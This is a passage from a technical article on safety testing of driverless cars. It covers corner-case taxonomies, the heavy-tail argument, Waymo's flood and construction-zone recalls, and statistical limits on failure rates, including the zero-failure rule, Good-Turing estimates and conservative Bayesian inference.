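The lack of determinacy was more widespread and in some cases large. When Apollo braked from 30 metres per second, it passed through 27.5 on the way down and stopped safely. When it started braking at 27.5, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed in the first test. For Autoware, the difference was 22 metres. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely after starting at 5 metres per second. When Li and colleagues started a new test 2.7 metres into the same manoeuvre, with the same speed and the other vehicle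 in the same place, the car accelerated more gently and collided.

Changes that should make no difference can also affect the result. Earlier tests by the same group found that some autopilots passed a test and then failed it when the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map without changing any distances or speeds. A street's direction is unlikely to appear in a table of test conditions, so a surrogate model would treat the original and rotated scenes as the same test. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when a second vehicle was behind that one, at 45 metres.

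Some searches find tests that no car could pass. AV-Fuzzer searches for accidents by controlling the vehicles around the car being tested, and an analysis cited by Li and colleagues found that those vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents it produced. Passing a test can be equally uninformative. If two vehicles approach a merging point at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of it, a car that ignores the other vehicle still passes whenever their distances from the point differ by more than 10 metres. Li and colleagues therefore count a test as relevant only if the car would fail without changing its speed.

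### What remains of boundary search

The failures that a search finds are still real, as long as a safe response was possible. DeepJanus and the straddle rule can find them even if the autopilot isn't rational. Bisection needs the autopilot to be close to rational, because it discards half the range after every test. Anyone who declares the safe side of a boundary known-acceptable without testing inside it relies on the same assumption.

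The results of Li and colleagues also support running many tests near the boundary. The most common failures occurred where an autopilot has to switch from waiting to driving on, often because it overestimated its ability to get through before the other vehicle. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the autopilots failed this way in between 47.5 and 71.5 per cent of tests, far more often than they failed in easier tests. These percentages depend partly on where Li and colleagues chose to test, so they are not failure rates in traffic. Nor are the percentages from any adaptive search, because it deliberately picks tests that are likely to fail.

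A team can check for irrational failures by running some of its tests in conditions that ought to be easy. If 5 per cent of the tests in some region would fail, 59 tests chosen at random from it have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. At a rate of 1 per cent, the most that the braking system's makers allow, the team would need 299 tests for the same chance. It should also vary how the car gets into each situation. If the car has to brake from 30 km/h, the team could let it approach at a steady 30 in some runs and slow to 30 from 50 in others.

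When an autopilot has both properties, a few hard tests can cover many situations. Li and colleagues show how to cover a range of starting speeds for a car joining a main road, if its braking and acceleration also change steadily with speed. A car that starts more slowly spends longer in the path of the approaching vehicle, while one that starts faster needs more room to stop behind the stationary vehicle. The team therefore uses the slowest speed in the range to set the required distance to the approaching vehicle, and the fastest to set the required distance to the stationary one. With at least this much room, a car starting at any speed in the range has a safe way through, and a rational autopilot will find it. Dividing the range into smaller intervals leaves fewer safe situations uncovered, and the team can calculate how many remain.

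Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to be testable in this way. For braking, this can be simple. A car that always slows down at the same rate b has the speed v after a distance x, where

v² = v₀² − 2bx

and v₀ is its starting speed. Starting again from any point along the way gives the same speeds from there on, so this kind of braking is determinate. Rationality is harder to design in, and Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end AI system.

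## Corner cases and conditions nobody listed

A boundary search covers only conditions already in the team's table, but a car on the road also meets conditions that nobody listed. An edge case is an input with one condition at an extreme value, such as a pedestrian with 80 per cent of the body hidden. A corner case is a rare or unforeseen input, and often each of its conditions is ordinary by itself. For the braking team, a wheelchair user crossing cobbles in fog, next to roadworks, would be a corner case. Both examples have a place in the table, so a coverage report can at least show that nobody has tested them. The table has no place for a person lying in the road or a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus, so the team could test every combination in it and still have no result for either.

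Unlisted conditions also affect the results the team already has, because every test has some value of every condition, listed or not. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The braking team's table lists the contrast of clothing but not its colour. A yellow raincoat on a grey street counts as "very high" contrast, which the team probably expects to be the easiest level. If the dummy always wore white in those tests, the team could record only clean stops and wrongly conclude that the system also brakes reliably for people in yellow coats.

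Other writers define these terms differently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also treat a corner case as a combination of normal conditions, but define an edge case as any rare situation that needs special design work. In the later essay, Koopman uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world, such as heavy coats for a system trained in summer. By that definition, the same scene can be an edge case for one system but not for another. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) similarly argues that familiar objects in odd places are a problem only for a model that relies on where objects usually are. The braking team can therefore use another company's list of corner cases for ideas, but can't treat it as complete for its own detector.

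### Five levels of corner case

In 2020, researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen sorted corner cases for cameras into five levels, roughly by how hard they are to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) added examples and suggested detection methods. A detector can warn the car while it is driving, or pick unusual scenes out of hours of recordings for later training and testing.

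| Level | What is unusual | Example | Suggested detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | All or part of the image is faulty | Glare at the end of a tunnel; dead pixels | Train a network on examples of the fault |
| Domain | The whole setting differs from the training data | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where traffic drives on the left | Measure how far the new pictures differ from the training pictures |
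| Object | An object of an unknown kind | A bear in a residential street | Find the parts of the picture where the network is unsure |
| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree on the street; a demonstration | Compare places and numbers with the usual ones |
| Scenario | An unusual sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Predict the next picture and compare it with the real one |

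A detector for glare can be trained on examples, because glare always looks much the same. Examples are little use at the object level, because a detector trained on bears and lions would learn to find those animals rather than unfamiliar objects in general. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore recommend training only on normal pictures and looking for signs of uncertainty, for instance by running several separately trained networks and checking where they disagree. At the domain level, they advise trying a detector on more than one unfamiliar setting, because a detector tuned to one change may miss others. At the scenario level, each picture can look normal on its own, so the detector has to compare pictures over time. These are mostly suggestions based on related research, and Breitenstein and colleagues did not test them against each other.

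Later work extended the scheme to other sensors. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) covers vehicles that combine several types of sensor. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) groups the levels into a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses a version that splits the pixel level into hardware faults, such as a broken lens, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, has its own entries.

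The levels can help the braking team find gaps in its table. The table's conditions for light, weather and the state of the lens cover much of the pixel and domain levels. At the object level it lists only five kinds of pedestrian, and at the scenario level it has almost nothing, since it records how the pedestrian is moving but not what happened a few seconds earlier. Some of what matters at the scenario level is not in the image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* gives the rule of driving slowly near parked cars because a child could appear, which the car needs beforehand because the image does not show the child.

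But a system may handle an unusual scene correctly. Breitenstein and colleagues' examples include rush-hour traffic jams and overtaking a cyclist, which many drivers experience every day. Conversely, Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows a detector missing a person standing next to a light pole. Nobody would search hours of recordings for that scene, because it looks ordinary to a human.

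### The heavy-tail argument

Suppose a company tests self-driving cars by driving them until something surprising happens, fixing the problem and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that this may never make the cars safe if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a huge number of kinds are each very rare but together make up a large share of all surprises.

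Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate this with two imaginary worlds where a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each met once every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each met once every 100 billion miles. In each world, a company tests for a billion miles and then fixes every kind it has seen.

If surprises arrive independently and every fix works perfectly, the rate of surprises that remains is easy to calculate. With N kinds that each occur once in m miles on average, the expected number per mile after t miles of testing is

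(N / m) × e^(−t/m).

The last column of the table adds a mixed world, in which half of all surprises come from common kinds and half from rare ones.

| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 | 50 common, 50,000 rare |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | 100 | 995 | 548 |
| Miles per surprise before the fixes | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
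| Miles per surprise after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.02 million |

In the world of rare kinds, the company makes almost a thousand successful repairs, but the car is only 1 per cent better. The mixed world may be more misleading in practice, because the first billion miles double the distance between surprises to 2.02 million miles, which looks like good progress. A second billion miles, with another round of repairs, raises that distance only to 2.04 million miles.

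All three companies have seen about 1,000 surprises, so they need to count how often each kind has turned up to tell whether they face a few common kinds or many rare ones. If there are a few common kinds, each has turned up about ten times, whereas if there are many rare kinds, nearly every kind seen so far has turned up once. Statisticians use such counts to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next input belongs to a kind never seen in testing.

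One reason to expect very many kinds of corner case is that ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a driver should do. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman's essay uses this example to show that a system's data can include plenty of people, poles and stop signs but still lack the combination that matters.

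The numbers in the two worlds are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides. The calculation also treats each kind as a separate problem. Retraining a learned system on one strange animal might improve its response to others, so one repair could remove many kinds at once. Koopman accepts that grouping surprises into broader classes helps. But a repair can also achieve less than the calculation assumes. In the essay, Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad habits hard to remove, but presents this as speculation.

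A driverless car that faces a heavy tail of rare situations is not necessarily more dangerous than a human driver, since people also meet situations they have never seen before. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Koopman agrees that the question is whether people can accept the remaining risk, not whether a company has caught every case, but thinks robotaxis are "easily a decade away" from an acceptable level of risk, if they can reach it at all.

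The assumption that surprises arrive independently is doubtful for a fleet. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a blizzard, a clock change or an evening of Halloween costumes affects many cars at once. A fault could therefore cause many accidents before anyone can repair it, even if its average rate over the year is tiny.

### Looking for corner cases

Experts can list dangers before anyone meets them on the road by going through each part of the system and its surroundings and asking what could go wrong. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* gives them a shared vocabulary for describing corner cases and assigning them to levels. This approach works well for a child behind a van or a truck that has lost its cargo, but badly for conditions that are harmless to people, such as the light haze that Koopman, Kane and Black give as an example of something that can make perception fail. Experts also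 overlook things outside their experience. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman describes a self-driving test car that went to Australia and had trouble with kangaroos because its method of estimating distance relied on an animal's feet being on the ground.

Recordings from real traffic contain things no expert thought of, and a fleet could have filmed kangaroos by chance. But recordings only include what has already happened where and when the cars drove. The team also has to find the unusual moments, usually with software like the detectors described above, which miss some of them. Crash records contain a higher proportion of dangerous situations, but most come from human drivers, who fail in different circumstances than a neural network does.

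A test can also omit conditions that appear in the crash records it is based on. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) draws on 143 crashes between passenger cars in China. The study concentrated on rear-end crashes, the most common type, and built its test scene from the most frequent value of almost every condition. The result was a dry, straight, six-lane road in clear daylight, with nothing blocking the view. This left out waterlogged roads (18 crashes), unlit roads at night (14) and obstructed views (32). If the seven listed conditions varied independently, only about 3 per cent of crashes would match the test scene on all seven. The true share is probably higher, since clear weather and dry roads go together, but the scene still leaves out most of the variety in the records.

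Zhou then ran a simulation search within this scene, on one sunny road, varying the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the braking of the car in front. These four variables gave 60,480 combinations. The search found 84 per cent of the combinations in which Baidu's Apollo autopilot crashed or came within two seconds of a collision. That is a high share, but the search could never have found a failure caused by standing water, because the simulation contained no standing water.

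This limit applies to all simulation. Koopman remarks that driving round the same simulated block a billion times, in the same weather, proves very little. Koopman, Kane and Black add that simulation saves testers from waiting for a rare event to happen again, but does not reduce the real miles needed to discover it. Ordinary cars with human drivers can collect many of those miles. Koopman, Kane and Black also warn against repairing a system until it passes a fixed set of simulations, because this removes only the faults that those simulations can reveal.

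A generator can create pictures that nobody has filmed. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) used a variational autoencoder, a model that turns a picture into a short list of numbers and back. Training pushes these lists towards a standard normal distribution, so most of them lie within a known range of distances from its centre, and a list at an unusual distance should produce a rare picture. Their program chooses such lists so that together they include every feasible combination of a few intervals of their values. It found 111 times as many faults as an earlier generator when both were set to produce rare pictures.

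Dola and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a truck against a bright sky. A generator that has learned about white trucks and bright skies separately might combine them, but it could not produce a kangaroo if its training data contained none. Koopman likewise expects generative AI to help with new combinations of familiar things, but doubts it will be enough.

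### Tests that no car could pass

People searching for corner cases can easily create unfair ones. Suppose a simulated child appears 5 metres in front of the braking team's car, which is travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes immediately, it needs about 14 metres to stop and will hit the child at 40 km/h. A perfect detector would fail this test too. Li and colleagues call the resulting error false rejection, meaning that a sound system looks bad because it was given a test it could not pass. Collision searches such as AV-Fuzzer are prone to this, since the surest way to cause a collision is to make it unavoidable.

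The team can still learn from the run if it changes the test oracle. It can compare the car's speed at impact with 40 km/h, the lowest speed achievable, rather than check whether the car stopped, and an impact at 50 km/h would mean the car never braked.

Whether a test is unfair can also depend on when it begins. The braking system does not set the car's speed, so the child's appearance is unmanageable for it. But a driverless car sets its own speed, so if the test starts 50 metres earlier, with a row of parked vans in view, the car could slow to 30 km/h and then stop in just under 5 metres. A collision at 50 km/h would then be a fair reason to reject the car.

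Li and colleagues avoid false rejection by testing under nominal conditions, in which the vehicle has no defects, other road users obey the traffic rules, and the road has no temporary construction sites. This makes failures easier to interpret, because the tester knows that the autopilot had a safe option. It also excludes some of the most troublesome parts of real driving, which they leave to other techniques, such as deliberately introducing faults. A team that adopts their rules has to do that other testing as well, or it won't know how the autopilot behaves in conditions such as roadworks.

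### Failures on the road

Companies sometimes describe an accident as a rare edge case when the conditions were ordinary. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman pointed out in slides that year that pedestrians in the road are to be expected. He also noted that immature technology will fail during testing, so the company should have made sure the safety driver was paying attention. Any list of conditions should have included a pedestrian in the road, and the weakness was in how the company ran the test.

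More recent cases involve Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads.

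Flooding was clearly on Waymo's list, since the car recognised it. The car failed in how it responded, so a better detector of unusual scenes would not have helped. The filing mentions no earlier tests of floods on faster roads, so either Waymo had not tested that combination or it had misjudged the results. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the operating domain to exclude more places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding. This did not change what a car would do when it met deep water, so the protection depends on predicting where the water will be.

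Waymo's problems with roadworks show a condition moving from one category to another. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the recall documents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway dangers, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, which more pictures of cones would help with. They would not help a car that recognises the zone but enters anyway because it has ranked the dangers wrongly.

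Waymo restricted freeway driving and began updating its software on 16 June. It returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). By then freeway construction zones were certainly a listed condition, and the company had judged the new software good enough to use. But Rivers reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November because the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere and issued another recall, for 4,488 vehicles.

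Whatever the status of roadworks in April, Waymo had listed the condition behind the autumn incidents and misjudged it. The June update may have helped, since eleven incidents do not give a failure rate without the number of closures the cars handled correctly, but it did not justify treating construction zones as known-acceptable.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is harder to classify. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city. Yoshida writes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Waymo had not trained its cars for a citywide power cut, although it had claimed 100 million driverless miles by the previous July. On that account, the condition was outside the tested region, and perhaps nobody had listed it. But a company could easily list a single dark traffic light as a condition and test it with one car.

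Such a test would still miss conditions that involve the whole fleet. Robotaxis send requests for help to remote staff when the driving software is uncertain, and Koopman advises companies to plan for a power cut that triggers many requests at once. The number of cars waiting for help affects performance, but it would not appear in a table that describes one car's situation.

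## Putting numbers on the tested and the unknown region

The team building the braking system wants to know how often it will fail, and cannot work that out from a list of clean runs and untested combinations. The team needs an upper limit on the failure rate in the conditions it tested, and an estimate of how much driving will take place in conditions it has not tested.

### What a clean record is worth

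Suppose the car hits the dummy with the same unknown probability p in every run, and no run affects another. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record cannot prove that p is zero, but it does count against values of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. With 5 per cent as the cut-off, the team solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and gets

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

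| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 500 clean runs at dusk are therefore good evidence that the car meets the requirement of at most one collision in 100 runs, but the ten clean runs in fog are compatible with a collision rate of one in four.

Engineers attach "95 per cent confidence" to such a limit. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the tests.

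To demonstrate the requirement, the team needs 299 runs if none ends in a collision, 473 if one does and 628 if two do. It has to choose one of these plans in advance, because a team that starts with 299 runs, extends to 473 after one collision and to 628 after two would have about a 9 per cent chance, instead of 5, of accepting a car with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the conditions in question. If the team used the same dummy in the same coat 300 times, the limit applies only to that dummy in that coat. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test evidence supports a claim about the system in use only to the extent that the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures each match reality.

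### Forty claims at once

A map of the operating domain contains many such claims. Suppose the team divides the conditions it has tested into 40 cells, each a group of similar combinations, such as dry streets in daylight at up to 20 km/h. The team makes 300 runs in each cell, choosing combinations at random in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, and the car stops short in all 12,000 runs. For any one cell taken alone, the limit is 1.0 per cent.

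With 40 cells, luck has 40 chances to mislead the team. If the true failure rate were just above 1.0 per cent everywhere, about two cells would still produce a clean record, and the team would wrongly count them as known-acceptable. To be 95 per cent confident that all 40 claims hold together, it can divide the permitted 5 per cent equally among the cells, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. The limit for each cell becomes

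1 − (0.05/40)^(1/300) = 2.2 per cent.

Getting every limit back down to 1.0 per cent would take 666 clean runs per cell.

The correction is necessary because the team judges each cell separately and would have kept the cells without collisions even if others had failed. If it had committed beforehand to rejecting the whole map after a single collision, the 1.0 per cent limit would cover all 40 cells at once, because any cell with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of having no collisions.

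If the team had spread the 12,000 runs over all the cells in proportion to traffic, a clean record would limit the average failure rate to 0.025 per cent. This is far lower than 2.2 per cent, but a cell that makes up 0.02 per cent of driving could fail every time without pushing the average above that limit. The average also changes if the car's owners drive more in some cells than the team expected, whereas the 2.2 per cent limit holds for any mix of driving across the 40 cells.

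Even the limit for one cell applies to an average over the combinations in it. A combination that makes up 1 per cent of a cell could fail in every run and add only 1 percentage point to the cell's failure rate, so these tests do not show that each combination meets the makers' requirement.

### Estimating the share of use that nobody has seen

No number of runs in the 40 cells shows how often the car will meet something outside them. For that, the team needs a record of ordinary driving. Suppose it fits cameras to cars with human drivers, picks 10,000 separate encounters with pedestrians at random, and sorts them into kinds. Most kinds turn up many times, but 120 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind, is

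kinds seen exactly once / observations = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2 per cent.

The British statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

An encounter in the record would have surprised someone who had seen the other 9,999 if none of them was of the same kind. This is true of 120 encounters, or 1.2 per cent of the record, so the next encounter should be a surprise about as often. In Koopman's imaginary world of many rare dangers, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, and the same method would correctly predict that 99 per cent of future surprises will be new.

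The estimate has a standard error of about

√(N₁ + 2N₂) / n,

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ the number seen twice and n the number of observations. If 60 kinds turned up twice, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points, and the missing mass probably lies between 0.9 and 1.5 per cent. Without relying on that approximation, the statistician Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that the typical error stays below 1/√n whatever the kinds and their frequencies. With 10,000 observations that is one percentage point, almost as large as the estimate itself.

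How the team sorts the encounters matters more than this statistical error. The missing mass is 100 per cent if the team treats every picture as its own kind, because all 10,000 kinds then occur once, and zero if it files everything under "pedestrian near a road". A kind is useful if the team has some reason to expect the detector to behave consistently within it. The team made the same judgement when it chose levels for its table. The encounters also have to be independent. Ten thousand pictures from the same ten drives would contain few kinds that occur only once, because neighbouring pictures look alike, so the estimate would be far too low.

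### A worst-case account

The team can now combine the two figures. Suppose the 40 cells cover every kind of encounter in the record, so that 98.8 per cent of future driving falls inside them. For that part, the team uses the limit of 2.2 per cent. It has no evidence for the other 1.2 per cent, so in the worst case the car fails every time there.

| Part of use | Share | Highest failure rate | Contribution | Contribution if tests cut the limit to 0.1% |
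|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 tested cells | 98.8% | 2.2% | 2.17% | 0.10% |
| Kinds never seen | 1.2% | 100% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Total | | | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Cutting the limit to 0.1 per cent in all 40 cells would take about 6,700 clean runs in each, or 267,000 altogether. At a minute per run, the test programme would grow from eight days to six months. The total would still be 1.3 per cent, and even infinitely many runs in the same cells could only bring it down to 1.2 per cent, because they cannot remove the unknown term.

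The 3.4 per cent counts every unseen encounter as a failure. It is not a forecast, because the car may well cope with most of them. If it failed in only a tenth, the unseen encounters would add 0.12 per cent instead of 1.2. But the team has no tests to support "a tenth", so anyone who uses such a figure should state it as an assumption. The 3.4 per cent is also not a strict upper limit, because 1.2 per cent is a best estimate of the missing mass. With 1.5 per cent, the top of its range, the total rises to 3.7 per cent.

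Kinds that appear in the record but lie outside the tested cells also belong in the unknown term. If 3 per cent of the encounters took place in snow, which the team has not tested, the unknown share would be 4.2 per cent. Testing in snow could remove most of that share. Removing the rest requires more observation and then tests of any new kinds that appear, which is slow if the remaining kinds have a heavy tail.

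### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 1 per cent is very high by the standards of aviation, where regulators expect a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the aviation rate takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or about 34 years for 10,000 copies running side by side.

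Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing software as a black box cannot establish failure rates this low. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each of three versions failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But versions written by different programmers tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low rates would require about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system directly.

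Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treats all values as equally likely and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is

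t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one is therefore only one half. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence in 1,000 failure-free hours must first observe 19,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that assessors could justify a claim of extreme reliability only if they had very strong grounds for believing it before the tests began. They doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could provide those grounds.

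*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only a few million miles.

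The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. Even cars ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of a death over that distance, and the fleet would then have to drive further. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that, if the cars' death rate equalled the human rate, measuring it to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take some 400 years.

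*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this mileage estimate, and others by the companies Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock derived that figure from the binomial formula. They did use the normal distribution for the 8.8 billion miles, but it is a reasonable approximation with 96 expected deaths.

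### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to safety figures it published that September. That is within 2 per cent of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it does not answer their question, because their calculation requires a record without deaths and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.

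For less extreme outcomes, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent. An earlier outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

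These rates are averages over the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeways where Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones in the autumn of 2026. None of the five metropolitan areas gets appreciable snowfall. Waymo also pools the miles of many software releases, because each release has too few miles on its own. The figures are therefore good evidence that the service as a whole has injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about the newest release, and practically no evidence about how the cars would drive in a Minneapolis blizzard.

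### Adding evidence from before the tests

All the calculations so far assume no knowledge of the car before its first mile. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem objects that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions". The researcher argues that it is more useful to ask how far driving raises the confidence those precautions already justify.

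Bayesian statistics can use test results to calculate confidence in a system's failure rate, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that assessors can rarely justify one, but may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

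Suppose the team wants to show that the failure rate is at most p, and is already confident to degree θ that it is at most g, a stricter limit. For a clean record, the most pessimistic prior puts the whole probability θ at exactly g and the rest just above p. This makes the good case look as bad as it can and the bad case as hard to detect as possible. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

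θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The table applies this to the braking requirement and to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In both cases the prior statement is that the true rate is at most a tenth of the limit, and the goal is 95 per cent confidence.

| Prior confidence | Clean runs to show at most 1 collision in 100 | Miles without a death to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 300 million |
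| 80% | 173 | 159 million |
| 90% | 83 | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out fairly sure needs much less driving than Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary mileage to a feasible level. But as the last row shows, someone who is 95 per cent confident at the start needs no test miles, so the whole claim depends on the reasons for that confidence. At 90 per cent, most of the claim still does. Any simulations among those reasons have to be realistic, and the team cannot count the same track tests both in the prior and as new evidence.

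The prior statement also has to be stricter than the claim. If the braking team can say only that it is 80 per cent confident in a rate of at most 1 in 100, then g equals p, and the formula gives 80 per cent however many clean runs follow. This is because the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 20 per cent at a rate so slightly above 1 in 100 that no test could tell the two rates apart.

Assessors of a simple shutdown program for a power plant can also assign some probability to the program having no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for driverless cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex job. The paper also drops the assumption that tests are independent, and finds that a record with some failures can allow confidence in a limit to grow towards certainty. If every run repeated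 the result of the one before, 300 clean runs would be worth no more than one. Only a record that mixes passes and failures can rule out such repetition.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the method to software updates, so that miles driven before an update count towards the new version, provided that the assessor can defend assumptions about improvement. It also cites other work that identifies circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability even with this method.

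The researcher in the mailing-list discussion concedes that such assumptions, for instance that conditions stay the same, are normally wrong. They are still useful for checking a claim, because a claim that fails even in the best possible conditions must be too optimistic.

### When use differs from testing

Distribution shift is a difference between how often conditions occur in testing and how often they occur in use. It can make the worst-case figure wrong even if the car and the test results stay the same. Suppose the makers sell the braking system in a mountain town where 30 per cent of winter driving takes place in snow, which the team never tested, and the rest falls in the 40 cells. The worst case is then 70 per cent of driving at 2.2 per cent plus 30 per cent at 100 per cent, or 31.5 per cent.

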